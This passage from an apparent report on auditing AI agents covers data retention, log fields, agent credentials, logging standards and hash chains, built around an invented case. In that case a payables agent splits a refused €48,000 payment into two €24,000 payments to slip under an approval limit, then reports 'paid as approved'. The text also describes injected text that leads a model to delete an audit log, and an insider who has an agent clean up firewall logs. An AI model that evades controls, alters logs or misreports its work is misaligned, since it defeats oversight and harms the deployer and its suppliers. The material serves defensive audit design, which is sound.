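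Zero retention has exceptions. Anthropic may keep content that its safety systems have flagged for up to two years. Some OpenAI endpoints, including the one for agents, can store data even for zero-retention customers, and outside tool servers have their own policies. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring retention for its strongest models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that Anthropic considers this essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. For its own strongest models, OpenAI is instead offering automated safety checks that work under zero retention, but customers must set up storage they control to use them. Neither policy is meant to help a deployer investigate a payment, and a deployer should not count on getting a copy of data that a developer keeps for its own security work.

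If the vendor uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version, the cloud provider handles the data under its own terms. The manufacturer could then spend weeks pressing Anthropic for a record that only the cloud provider might have.

The evidence a customer is least likely to see is the raw reasoning that current models write before they act. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that customers can get a summary written by a different model, but never the original text. The newest models return a summary only if the customer requests one. OpenAI's API does not return the reasoning text either. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written for its older o3 and o4-mini models, gives safety as the reason for showing users only summaries.

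Both companies can return an encrypted copy of the reasoning so that the model can continue from where it stopped. The customer's software sends the copy back, but the customer cannot read it. A vendor that stores these copies could ask the model developer to decrypt them later. The developer might not agree to do so for a commercial dispute, though, and might no longer be able to after several years.

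Losing the record of the model's reasoning does less damage than losing the record of its tool calls because, as IMDA warns, written reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did. In the invented case, the tool calls would prove the refusal and the split, whatever the model wrote between them. The reasoning might help the vendor's engineers find the fault, but an investigator should not treat it as reliable evidence of what happened.

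Companies that use the developers' own applications can export more. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes an export for enterprise customers that contains prompts, answers, and tool calls with their results. Each of the model's messages is labeled with the model's name. Anthropic stores sessions from employees' computers for six years by default. The export omits the standing instructions, the tool definitions and all reasoning. It also shortens long tool inputs and results to 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer requests more, and replaces PDFs and images with placeholders. If the false bank details had arrived in a PDF, an investigator might see that the agent had received a document but be unable to read it.

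The export also leaves out whole sessions if Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran them through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock. When a reviewer looks up a session on an employee's computer, a "not found" error can mean that the session never existed, the reviewer lacks access to it, zero retention applied, or the record has expired. Anthropic also cautions that these transcripts show the requests to Claude and its replies, "not what occurred on the device".

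OpenAI keeps ChatGPT Enterprise compliance logs for only 30 days, so a customer that wants a longer history has to download them continuously. Elastic, whose software imports these logs, says they include workspace agent runs, those agents' calls to connected services, and Codex's tool calls. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes a different log for API customers, which records administrative activity such as what happens to access keys. A vendor could therefore truthfully tell the manufacturer that OpenAI provides an audit log, even though that log would probably contain nothing about the payment.

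### Which company could do the reconstructing

The manufacturer is the obvious candidate because the supplier will call it first, and the law will usually treat the payment as the manufacturer's act. It also has sources of evidence that no other company has: the approvals, the history of dealings with the supplier, and the employee who started the task.

Other companies hold much of what the deployer needs to reconstruct the actions, and the deployer may employ nobody who can read a log of several hundred tool calls. It also has a reason to be selective, since a company that is blaming its vendor may prefer not to mention the weakness in its own threshold.

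Practitioners doubt that deployers can keep track of even their own agents. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* draws on interviews with ten governance specialists and a survey of 370 executives. It describes companies where employees without technical training have used simple tools to build thousands of agents, while oversight has not kept pace. These agents usually run with their creator's access rights. One interviewee in healthcare explained that colleagues who borrow such an agent can reach patient data they could not open directly. A log that records only the creator's identity would then point to the wrong person.

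The number of agents is also growing. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that releases accelerated sharply in 2025 while agents became more autonomous, citing the AI Agent Index 2025, a catalogue of deployed agents. Their report on agents is a companion to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale.

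These doubts are mostly about supervising agents while they work, and reconstruction takes less work. A deployer has to record every agent that can do harm, but it only has to study the runs that someone disputes. However, the interviews show that a company cannot reconstruct the actions of an agent it does not know it has. One practitioner's advice was to "start with a catalog" of agents, which takes little work compared with watching them all. In the survey, 76.1% of the executives rated audit trails as critical or highly critical. This is weaker evidence because it measures what they want, and because the researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software.

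The agent vendor could probably reconstruct a run faster than the manufacturer. It knows the product, it usually operates the agent loop, and it can build the logging once and spread the cost across its customers. It can also compare cases across customers.

If the developer had to reconstruct the agent's actions, it would be investigating its own product while a customer prepared a claim against it. To reconstruct any customer's payments on its own, it would also have to store every customer's payment data, including supplier names and bank details, which many customers would refuse to allow. Customers can check only part of what happens to data they leave with a developer. Under Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, for instance, the company logs each time its staff manually view covered content, but does not log automated processing.

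The model developer is a worse choice than the agent vendor. It sees the text that enters and leaves the model, and may keep it for 30 days. When the vendor's software executes the tools, the model developer knows whether a payment succeeded only from what that software reports back, and it cannot see the manufacturer's approvals.

When several agents share a task, software called the orchestration layer assigns the work and passes results between them. The platform, the agent vendor or the deployer may run this layer. Whoever runs it can see what each agent passed to which other agent, and in what order, which the individual agents' logs may not show. Keeping this record takes little extra work because the data already passes through the operator's systems. A platform also has less at stake in a missing €48,000 than the manufacturer or the vendor does. It still has an interest in the outcome,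 though, because its own security failure might have caused the loss, and the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot described earlier shows that a platform's logs can fail without customers learning of it. A platform also cannot judge whether a change of bank details made sense.

An outside custodian would hold a copy of the record for the parties and release it under conditions they had agreed, much as an escrow agent holds the documents for a house sale. It has the least reason to conceal anything, although it could lose a client by being strict with the deployer that pays it. It can protect the record it receives but can't fill any gaps, because it knows only what the others send it. It also adds a fee and another place from which confidential data could leak. A leak matters less if the deployer encrypts the copy, but then the custodian can't check what it is holding.

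A custodian would probably cost more than it was worth for two payments of €24,000. It is easier to justify when an agent moves millions, or when the people whose conduct is in question could alter the deployer's log.

On balance, the deployer should be the party that must be able to reconstruct what the agent did. It has to answer the supplier, and it is the only company that can combine the agent's actions with the business reasons for them. Its weaknesses are also the easiest to fix, because it can get access through a contract and hire people with the necessary skills. Those measures would not remove the vendor's conflict of interest. The deployer needs its own copy of the tool calls, since a right to request them is worth little after the vendor has deleted them or gone bankrupt. The vendor should also keep a copy, so that if the manufacturer's version omitted the threshold, or the vendor's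 omitted the refusal, the other company would have the motive and the means to point it out.

### How the frameworks divide the work

The Singapore Consensus companion report and IMDA's framework both divide the work instead of giving it all to one company. Bengio and colleagues ask agent developers to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. They also ask developers to give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers configure the logging for their own circumstances, protect the logs, make them tamper-evident and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestration layer must keep their records coherent, even when the agents belong to different organisations.

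In a separate principle on identity, Bengio and colleagues ask model developers to signal when a model has changed materially, such as through additional training or an upgrade. Agent developers should build credentials that prove who authorised an agent and within what limits, and deployers should manage those credentials. Cloud platforms should tie the credentials to a trusted environment so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere.

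This division makes sense for the invented payment, because only the vendor can make its agent log refused tool calls, and only the manufacturer knows that a refused payment deserves an alert and a refused mailbox search usually doesn't. Two parts of the division are harder to carry out.

An agent vendor that builds on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models through the API cannot log the full reasoning, because the model developers do not provide it. The vendor can store at most a summary and an encrypted copy. Either the model developers would have to change their terms, or the recommendation to log reasoning has to mean logging summaries.

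The other difficulty arises when there is no single orchestration layer. Suppose the supplier also used an agent, which sent invoices and answered queries from the manufacturer's agent. Each company would run its own system and could not see the other's internal steps. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* fear even longer chains, in which a company's agent deals with an outside agent that reaches a fourth or fifth party without authorisation. The two companies could at least agree to attach the same reference, such as the invoice number, to every message and log entry, so that an investigator could later match their records.

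IMDA puts more of the responsibility on the deployer. Version 1.5 of its framework, updated in June 2026, distinguishes between platform providers, system providers that build the agent, model developers and tool suppliers. The deployer should set out in its contracts who does what, particularly on security, performance guarantees and data protection. If a contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

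Several of IMDA's recommendations would make reconstruction easier. Every agent should have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The company should record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user, and what authority that user had delegated. It should prevent anyone from deleting the records of an agent's failures. It should also review the whole system after a model update, though a small change to the agent's instructions may need only a light review.

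That last distinction suits an agent that makes payments less well than it suits most agents. Adding one sentence that tells the agent to "complete the payment run whenever possible" could change how it responds to a refusal as much as a new model would.

Both documents are non-binding guidance. Developers of AI systems contributed to the companion report, and Bengio and colleagues call its findings exploratory. Bengio and colleagues define auditability as the ability of "authorised parties" to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions, but they don't specify who those parties are. IMDA makes the deployer accountable, but neither framework specifies what someone outside the deployer may demand to see.

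### What the supplier should be able to obtain

The supplier needs to establish only that it has not received its money and that the fault did not begin in its own mailbox, so it does not need to reconstruct the agent's run. The manufacturer should give it the dates and amounts of the two payments, enough of the destination account number to show that the account is not the supplier's, and the full email requesting the change, with the technical headers that help to trace its origin. The manufacturer should also say whether anyone telephoned to confirm the new details. The supplier should get all this within days, while there is still some chance of tracing the money and before any intruder in its mailbox writes to other customers.

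The manufacturer has good reasons to withhold the complete log. The log may contain other suppliers' prices and bank details, and it would show a fraudster which payments go through without approval. It can also contain passwords. Anthropic, for instance, warns that its exported transcripts do not mask credentials or personal data.

The manufacturer decides what goes into a summary, so it could tell the supplier that "the payment passed our controls", which would be true of each €24,000 payment but misleading. The supplier should therefore be able to ask specific questions, such as whether the agent had attempted any other payment of the same invoice, and get a written answer from a named person. It should also be able to require the manufacturer to preserve the underlying record. If the parties still disagree, an independent verifier can read the full log in confidence and report only on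 the disputed points.

IMDA says that organisations should give an agent's users enough information to hold the organisation accountable, and a human contact for complaints about a malfunction or a decision. The supplier is not a user. It never chose to deal with the agent and might not have known it existed, but it depends on the agent's work as much as a user does, so it makes sense to give it the same protection.

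An individual whom an agent has assessed needs more information than a supplier does. The supplier can see from its own bank statement that the money is missing. A rejected job applicant may have no evidence beyond the rejection, as the plaintiffs in the Workday case found when the court refused them the employers' data. People assessed by an agent should be able to obtain the information about them that it used, the score or recommendation it gave, and whether a human reviewed it, because otherwise they can't tell whether there is anything to dispute.

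### Assigning the evidence in the invented case

Before switching the agent on, the manufacturer could give each kind of evidence a single owner. The owner should be a named person with a deputy, because a request sent to "the vendor" can pass between departments until the data expires.

| Evidence | Owner | What the owner must be able to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Task and payment settings | Manufacturer's accounts-payable manager | The employee's request, and the threshold in force that day |
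| Standing instructions and tool definitions | Agent vendor's product manager | A dated copy of the version in use |
| Tool calls and results | Manufacturer's IT security manager | The manufacturer's own copy of every call, including refused ones |
| Model version | Agent vendor's head of engineering | The exact model behind each run, and the dates of changes |
| Reasoning | Agent vendor's head of engineering | Any summaries, and the encrypted copies in unaltered form |
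| Approvals | Manufacturer's financial controller | Who approved which payment, or confirmation that nobody did |
| Platform logs | Agent vendor's security manager, who controls the platform account | Sign-ins and use of the agent's credentials |
| Bank and supplier records | Manufacturer's treasurer | The bank's confirmation of both payments, and the history of changes to the supplier's details |

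Someone also has to reconstruct what the agent did. The accounts-payable manager is a poor choice because he or she may have set the threshold. An internal auditor would be better, or the financial controller if the company is too small to have an auditor.

Four of the eight kinds of evidence belong to people who work for the vendor. The manufacturer can't give them orders, so it has to obtain their cooperation through the contract, which should cover at least five matters.

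**Access to records.** The vendor should send the manufacturer a copy of each tool call and its result as the agent works, in a format that other software can read. IMDA suggests using established standards such as OpenTelemetry, which many companies already use to collect records from their software. The contract clause has to specify the content as well as the format. For example, the OpenTelemetry feeds from Anthropic's own applications contain shortened summaries of tool inputs and normally describe a tool's result by details such as its size and whether the call succeeded. For a payment agent, the manufacturer needs the amount, the account number and the text of any refusal. Its right to records made during the contract should continue after the contract ends, because a dispute may well be the reason for ending it.

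The manufacturer should keep its copy of the logs for as long as a supplier could sue under national law, which is often several years. The vendor should keep its own copy and its old configurations for the same period. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply to this agent. The contract should also state whether the vendor has a zero-retention agreement with its model developer. Such an agreement is acceptable if the vendor logs everything itself, but the manufacturer should know that no third copy exists.

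The vendor should announce changes to the model, the standing instructions and the tools before they take effect, or on the same day if it has to repair a security flaw. It can announce only the changes it knows about, so it needs the model developer to promise it the same notice. The manufacturer could then repeat a few tests on the new version, including one in which the approval rule should block a payment.

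After an incident, the vendor should stop deleting any records from the disputed runs within one working day of a written request, and ask the platform and the model developer to do the same. Speed matters because records may expire in the meantime. Anthropic, for example, stores each message from sessions on employees' computers for the retention period that applied when it captured the message, and a later extension does not restore expired content. The clause should also bind the manufacturer, since the vendor may need the approval records to defend itself.

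The vendor should help with investigations by naming an engineer who will explain the log and answer written questions within a fixed number of days, and by cooperating with an independent verifier. The parties should agree on the hourly rate for this help when they sign the contract. Otherwise the vendor can set its price when the manufacturer can't get the help from anyone else. It would be fair for the vendor to bear the cost if its product turns out to be at fault. The contract should also say whether that cost counts towards the vendor's liability cap, which was only €12,000 in the invented case.

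A large manufacturer could probably negotiate most of this. A company that pays €12,000 a year may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, and the vendor may be in the same position with its model developer. The smaller company can still follow IMDA's advice and narrow the agent's task. If the agent only prepared payments and an employee released them in the bank's own software, the bank would have a record of who released each one, and the company wouldn't need to ask the vendor. The employee might still miss the false account number.

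## Recording what the agent did

The hypothetical manufacturer's own copy of every tool call must include the details an auditor needs. Engineers often design logs to find faults, so the logs record timings and error codes, but an auditor wants to know whether a payment followed the rules and who authorised it. Nobody can look up a detail the software never recorded, so the manufacturer has to choose the fields before the agent makes its first payment.

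### What an auditor has to be able to decide

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor should be able to reach and work back to the evidence it requires. To reach a defensible verdict, the auditor must establish what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the supporting record from alteration. Each depends on a different property of the agent system. Nian and colleagues call these properties the five dimensions of auditability and propose two measures for each.

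| Dimension | The auditor's question | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; share of the necessary details that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record shows, such as refusals, retries and approvals; amount of the run that is missing |
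| Policy checkability | Did the action comply, and can the record settle it? | Share of rules that the record can decide; time between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Strength of the protection against alteration, on a four-level scale; time needed to verify it |

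Suppose the invented run contained five relevant tool calls: reading the email, changing the supplier's bank details, attempting the €48,000 payment that was refused, and making the two payments of €24,000. A log that leaves out the refused payment covers four of the five actions, or 80%. If each payment entry needs six details and the log keeps only the tool's name, the time and the result, it also leaves out half the details of each payment it records.

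These averages can mislead because they give every action the same weight. In a run with 300 relevant calls, a log that missed only the refusal would score 99.7%, but the auditor would still lack the most important fact. Nian and colleagues let each company set its own pass marks and give no guidance on how to choose them. A company whose agent moves money should require the log to include every refused payment, whatever the average score.

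Nobody can calculate coverage from the log alone, because the calculation also requires knowing what the agent did. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that a record without an approval phase could mean either that there was no approval or that the software failed to record one. Markers at the start and end of each phase may help to distinguish the two. The manufacturer can also stage a run whose steps it already knows, including a payment that the rule should block, and compare the log with those steps.

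### How one missing field defeats a whole class of rules

Nian and colleagues analyze only rules that a program could check from recorded fields, such as "this tool requires prior approval". They prove that a single missing field can make such a rule undecidable, however much else the company logs.

The manufacturer's rule is that a person must approve any payment above €25,000. If the log has no field for approval, it could be identical for two evenings on which the agent pays a supplier €60,000, even though the financial controller approved the first payment and nobody approved the second. If everything else was the same, anyone who reads only the log has to reach the same conclusion about whether the rule was followed on each evening, and will be wrong about one of them. More entries about timings, prompts and bank references would not help, because they would also match.

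In the formal proof, deciding whether a rule was followed requires every field the rule depends on, so nobody can decide if one of those fields is missing from every relevant entry. This requirement is slightly too strict for individual payments, since a payment of €24,000 complies with the manufacturer's rule whether or not anyone approved it.

The same gap prevents an auditor from using the agent's log to check any other rule that depends on approval, such as a rule that a person must clear each new supplier or that a second employee must confirm a change of bank details. If four of the manufacturer's ten rules depend on approvals, the auditor can check at most six from the log. If the approval system holds the missing field, the auditor can check the other rules too, provided both systems recorded a common reference, such as the invoice number.

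### Indirect evidence from six open-source projects

It is hard to say how many existing agents keep an adequate record. Nian and colleagues report 617 security findings in six projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The findings come from Agent Audit, a program that some of the researchers developed, which inspects source code without running it. The program classed 269 of the findings as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without validating it.

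Nian and colleagues argue that security is a prerequisite for auditability, because an agent with unvalidated tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. This is reasonable, but an agent's security does not determine whether it keeps a complete log. The scan did not measure whether the projects recorded approvals or refusals.

Some of the findings are also unconfirmed. When a later version of the program scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it produced 680 findings and automatically classed 615 of them as likely false positives. None of the six projects is a commercial product like the one the manufacturer bought, and a vendor may have internal logging that outsiders cannot see. The scan of the six projects suggests that developers of well-known open-source agents often neglect basic safeguards, but it doesn't show what a deployer's own vendor records.

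### The record of the invented payment

A record adequate for the invented case would need nine fields. The software can write the first five once per run and the other four for every tool call they apply to.

| Field | Entry in the invented case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Pay the supplier invoices due today", with a run number and start time | Whether the job included changing bank details |
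| User | The employee who gave the task, by staff number | Who asked for the run |
| Agent identity | Payables agent 3, using its own credential | Whether the agent or a person acted |
| Delegation chain | Employee, payables agent, payment tool, with the permission granted at each step | On whose authority the payment went out |
| Model and configuration version | Exact model, version of the standing instructions, and the €25,000 threshold | Whether the behaviour followed an update |
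| Retrieved email | Full text, attachments and technical headers, as the agent received them | Where the new account number came from |
| Tool arguments | Amount, destination account and invoice number | Whether two payments belong to one invoice |
| Policy decision | The rule applied, whether it allowed the call, and who approved it, if anyone | Whether the control worked |
| Result | The refusal message or the bank's payment reference | Whether money moved |

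The tool calls would then appear in this order:

| Time | Tool call | Policy decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:04:10 | Read the email | Allowed | Email returned |
| 22:04:31 | Change the supplier's account number | Allowed | Change saved |
| 22:05:02 | Pay €48,000 on invoice 7731 | Refused: above €25,000, no approval | No money moved |
| 22:05:20 | Pay €24,000 on invoice 7731 | Allowed: below the threshold | Payment sent |
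| 22:05:24 | Pay €24,000 on invoice 7731 | Allowed: below the threshold | Payment sent |

A log of only successful actions would omit the third line. The two remaining payments are below the approval threshold, so an auditor who tested them against the rule would correctly report that both complied. A careful auditor might notice that they share an invoice number, but companies often pay invoices in instalments. The third line makes that explanation very unlikely, because the agent requested half the amount 18 seconds after the limit blocked its request for the full amount.

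Recording invoice numbers also lets the auditor check more rules. For example, the manufacturer might sensibly require a person to approve payments on one invoice once they total more than €25,000. The two payments would break that rule, but the auditor could not prove it from a log without invoice numbers.

To capture refusals, the software that applies the rule has to log every decision it makes. Nian and colleagues report tests of such software, Aegis, which also comes from their own group. It intercepts each tool call before execution and records the tool's name, the arguments, the output, the time and the decision. Delay is a poor reason to leave refusals out, because Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

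The full email is necessary because the five tool calls would be the same whoever had the idea of splitting the payment. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the US standards institute and two security agencies, written mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent compromises its operator's controls through significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. If the email only gave a new account number, the agent split the payment without instruction, and the case fits the definition. If the email also asked for instalments below €25,000, an attacker directed the split, and the case does not fit.

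An investigator would also benefit if the record linked the account number in each payment to the email that supplied it. Nian and colleagues point out that an ordinary trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so the investigator has to infer the connection. The agent's final message, "paid as approved", belongs in the record too, as a claim to check against the other entries.

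### Whose name the action carries

Suppose the employee had given the agent her own login. The accounting software would record that she changed the supplier's account number at 22:04:31 and then ordered the payments. She could not use that record to prove that she was at home, and if she had committed the fraud herself, she could blame the agent. An intruder with her password would leave the same entries. According to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who performed an action so that they cannot credibly deny it.

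Many people nevertheless share their logins with agents because this gets an agent working quickly. Giving the agent a permanent access key is also quick, but anyone who obtains the key can use it, so its appearance in a log does not prove which program or person acted. Like IMDA, NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, bound to that of the user or system operating it. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide adds that a company should keep a register of its agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and deny access to any that are not listed.

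"On behalf of" credentials identify the agent separately from the employee while recording that it acts for them. Bengio and colleagues describe this approach, and the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, recommends it. The agent identifies itself as an agent and separately proves what the user has allowed it to do. After the employee signs in and assigns the task, the company's identity service issues a short-lived credential that names the employee as the source of authority and the agent as the actor, and limits what the agent may do. The agent presents the credential with each request, and the payment system checks it and logs both names.

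Much of the technology exists. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, supports short-lived and narrow permissions. NIST also mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an extension for more specific permissions, which might limit an agent to paying a single invoice. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is designed to pass the authorisation along a chain of people and agents, so that authority narrows each time one delegates to the next.

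Two names in a log entry still don't show what the employee agreed to. She authorised a payment run, but whether that included changing a supplier's bank details depends on the task and the permissions at each step. The delegation chain should record those permissions. It should also go back further than the last program that acted. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent passes a task to a second, which uses an outside tool to obtain sensitive data. If the log names only the second agent, nobody can trace the request to its origin. Aegis has a similar weakness because it records only the immediate actor and the session.

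The invented payments went out at 22:05, when the employee had probably signed off. Bengio and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance whether an agent's credentials expire, transfer to someone else or need fresh authorisation when the agent outlasts the user's session. Some systems create temporary agents that last for only one task. Their credentials can expire with them, but the record has to keep each one's identifier and the name of the agent that created it. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's guide, agents could delegate without approval only if the grant has an expiry time and is recorded.

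An approval also does not by itself prove that the approver checked the request. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests begin to click "allow" without reading them. The record should therefore include what the approver saw and how long they took to respond. If the controller had approved the new bank details within two seconds, on a screen that did not show the old account number, an investigator would have good reason to doubt that the controller had checked them.

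### How much to keep

Metadata records facts about a tool call, such as its time, its size and whether it succeeded, but not its content. It takes little space and exposes less of what is confidential, but it could not show that the two invented payments went to a new account. The manufacturer should keep the full arguments and results of any call that changes something, such as a payment, a supplier record or an outgoing email, along with whatever the agent read earlier in the same run. Metadata is enough for a mailbox search that found nothing.

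This division can fail when an instruction comes from an earlier run. An agent might read a fraudulent email on Monday, save the new account number in its memory and use it on Friday. Friday's record would not contain the email. The software should therefore record what the agent retrieves from memory and where each item came from.

A log that records full content is a target for attackers. NIST notes that companies often leave access keys unprotected in logs, and Bengio and colleagues cite Google's advice to secure logs separately because they can contain sensitive inputs. The software should remove passwords and keys before it writes an entry, but it should keep the destination account of a payment because an investigator will look for that first.

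The manufacturer has less choice about recording the model's reasoning, because model developers withhold the full text. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide recommends monitoring internal reasoning and flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. If a summary from the invented run contained the phrase "splitting the payment to stay within the limit", it would give the investigator a strong lead, although written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision. The manufacturer should record every action, but reasoning summaries are optional and it can delete them sooner.

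Data protection law is a reason not to keep everything. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The name of a large supplier's bookkeeper and the account number of a self-employed electrician are both personal data, but the large supplier's own account number is not. The GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data it needs for legal claims, but keeping every email an agent has read in case one matters would be hard to justify.

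Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption, but do not establish which of these preserve enough evidence for an audit. One workable arrangement is to store content separately from the core record. The manufacturer could keep records of payments, policy decisions and approvals, along with the emails that led to a payment or a change of bank details, for as long as a supplier could sue. It could delete other emails after a few months unless a dispute had begun. The core record would still show when the agent had read a deleted email. The drawback is that an investigator may later want a deleted email that had looked irrelevant.

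### Why agent logs are large and hard to read

The Australian Signals Directorate's guide, produced by six agencies, lists the size and quality of agent logs among the risks to accountability. Long chains of reasoning and large amounts of background data make the logs big, and much of the content is repetitive, loosely structured or useless for oversight.

Much of the repetition can come from the agent loop, because the model receives the whole conversation again after each tool call. Suppose a run has 300 tool calls and each adds 4 kilobytes. Storing each addition once takes 1.2 megabytes. Storing everything the model received at each step takes 4 kilobytes for the first call, 8 for the second and so on up to 1,200, which comes to about 181 megabytes. Over 10,000 runs a year, the first method takes 12 gigabytes and the second takes 1.8 terabytes.

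Most companies could afford to store even the larger amount, but an investigator would have to search through about 150 times as much text for the same information. The agencies recommend storage-efficient logging that keeps critical information, but they don't name a method. Storing each addition once is an obvious candidate. The software would also have to record each time it replaced the conversation with a shorter version, because the model then worked from that version. If the shorter version left out the refusal, that might help explain why the agent reported "paid as approved".

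Fragmented logs are harder to fix than large ones. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an error occurs while several agents work together to approve payments or update records. One agent plans, another retrieves information and a third acts. The error results from a chain of decisions spread across separate logs, so it is difficult to tell which agent or design choice caused it. Tools may also operate where the company does not monitor them. The agencies recommend keeping a unified log of all exchanges between agents and recording tool results in a form that people can read.

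### What the standards offer so far

A common format would let an auditor combine logs from several companies. The best-known candidate for agents is OpenTelemetry's unfinished set of conventions for generative AI, which gives standard names to items such as model operations and tool calls. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions, still marked as in development, to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August.

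The field names have also changed between versions. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and version 1.38 added details of tool calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells existing software to keep using its older version of the conventions by default, so an auditor who searches for the new name could miss entries from programs that still use the old one. Greptime's summary of versions 1.37 to 1.41 mentions no field for approvals or policy decisions. The manufacturer should expect to define those fields itself, and to have its vendor state which version of the conventions the vendor uses.

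*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970 (*Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*), reached its final draft in spring 2026. It was still at that stage in September. The standard covers the capabilities, requirements and information model for logging events in AI systems, and is meant to be used alongside a risk management system. A separate European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment in May 2026 and is forecast for publication in May 2027. The European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 should follow in June 2027.

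Both standards are meant to support the EU AI Act's article on logging. If those forecasts hold, they will be available about six months before the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, which leaves providers little time to redesign a product. The hypothetical payables agent falls outside those duties, but the manufacturer could still require its vendor to follow the standards once they are available.

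NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) how companies could bind an agent's actions to a human authorisation and log them verifiably. Galluzzo reported in an August blog post, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST then published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) on 27 October. In mid-November, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments.

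The centre plans to publish a practical guide with examples built in its laboratories. Its first project will cover agents inside a company and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it may not help when a supplier's agent deals with the manufacturer's agent.

Until these standards are ready, a buyer can use the Auditability Card that Nian and colleagues propose. On it, a vendor states which actions and phases its product records, which rules an auditor can check, how far back the chain of responsibility goes, what protects the record, and what happens if logs are missing. According to its sample card, Aegis keeps an incomplete record of delegation and has no built-in way to recover missing logs. The manufacturer could attach the vendor's answers to the contract and test the answer about refused payments before the agent gets access to the bank account.

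## Protecting the record against alteration and omission

In the hypothetical case, the manufacturer keeps the log that includes refused payments, even though that log is evidence of a weakness in its own approval rule. One of its system administrators could delete the record of the refusal in seconds.

The agent may be able to alter the log too. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide describes an agent that installs security updates and can write to almost any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. An outsider can also plant such an instruction. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises customer feedback. Text hidden in the feedback leads the model to request a database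 command that reads the table of users and then deletes the audit log.

The Australian guide, issued by six agencies, advises companies to isolate agents in environments with no write access to logs, so other software has to record the agent's tool calls. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, which still allows routine deletion when a retention period ends. These measures restrain the agent and anyone who works through it, but not the administrator who runs the logging software.

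### How a hash chain exposes a change

Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not let users change or delete old ones. It is a sensible first step, but an administrator may be able to switch the restriction off or replace the whole file, so an outsider needs a way to check the contents.

A hash is a short value that software calculates from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different hash. SHA-256, the function that most of these systems use, produces a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash.

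A simplified version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment in thousands of euros, divides the total by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so its previous hash counts as 0.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after someone changes the first amount to €24,000 and rebuilds the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay €48,000: refused | 48 | 24 |
| 2. Pay €24,000: sent | 69 | 95 |
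| 3. Pay €24,000: sent | 22 | 10 |

An administrator might change the first amount to €24,000 so that the refusal looks like a technical failure followed by a retry. Anyone who recalculates the first hash then gets 24, but the log still has 48. If the administrator corrects that hash, recalculating the second one gives 95 instead of the logged 69. To hide the change, the administrator has to replace every hash to the end of the chain.

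A deployer that controls the whole chain can rebuild it this way, and a computer can do so quickly even for a long log. The rebuilt chain of 24, 95 and 10 is consistent, so only someone who kept one of the original hashes, such as the final 22, can tell that it is not the original. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, describes the same limit. Its chain exposes edits and deletions, but it exposes a privileged user's rewrite of the whole table only if someone outside holds a copy of the latest hash.

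Deleting the newest entries takes even less work. Without the third entry, the chain ends at 69 and every remaining hash is correct. Cryptographers call this a truncation attack, and detecting it also requires an outside copy.

### Signatures and deposited hashes

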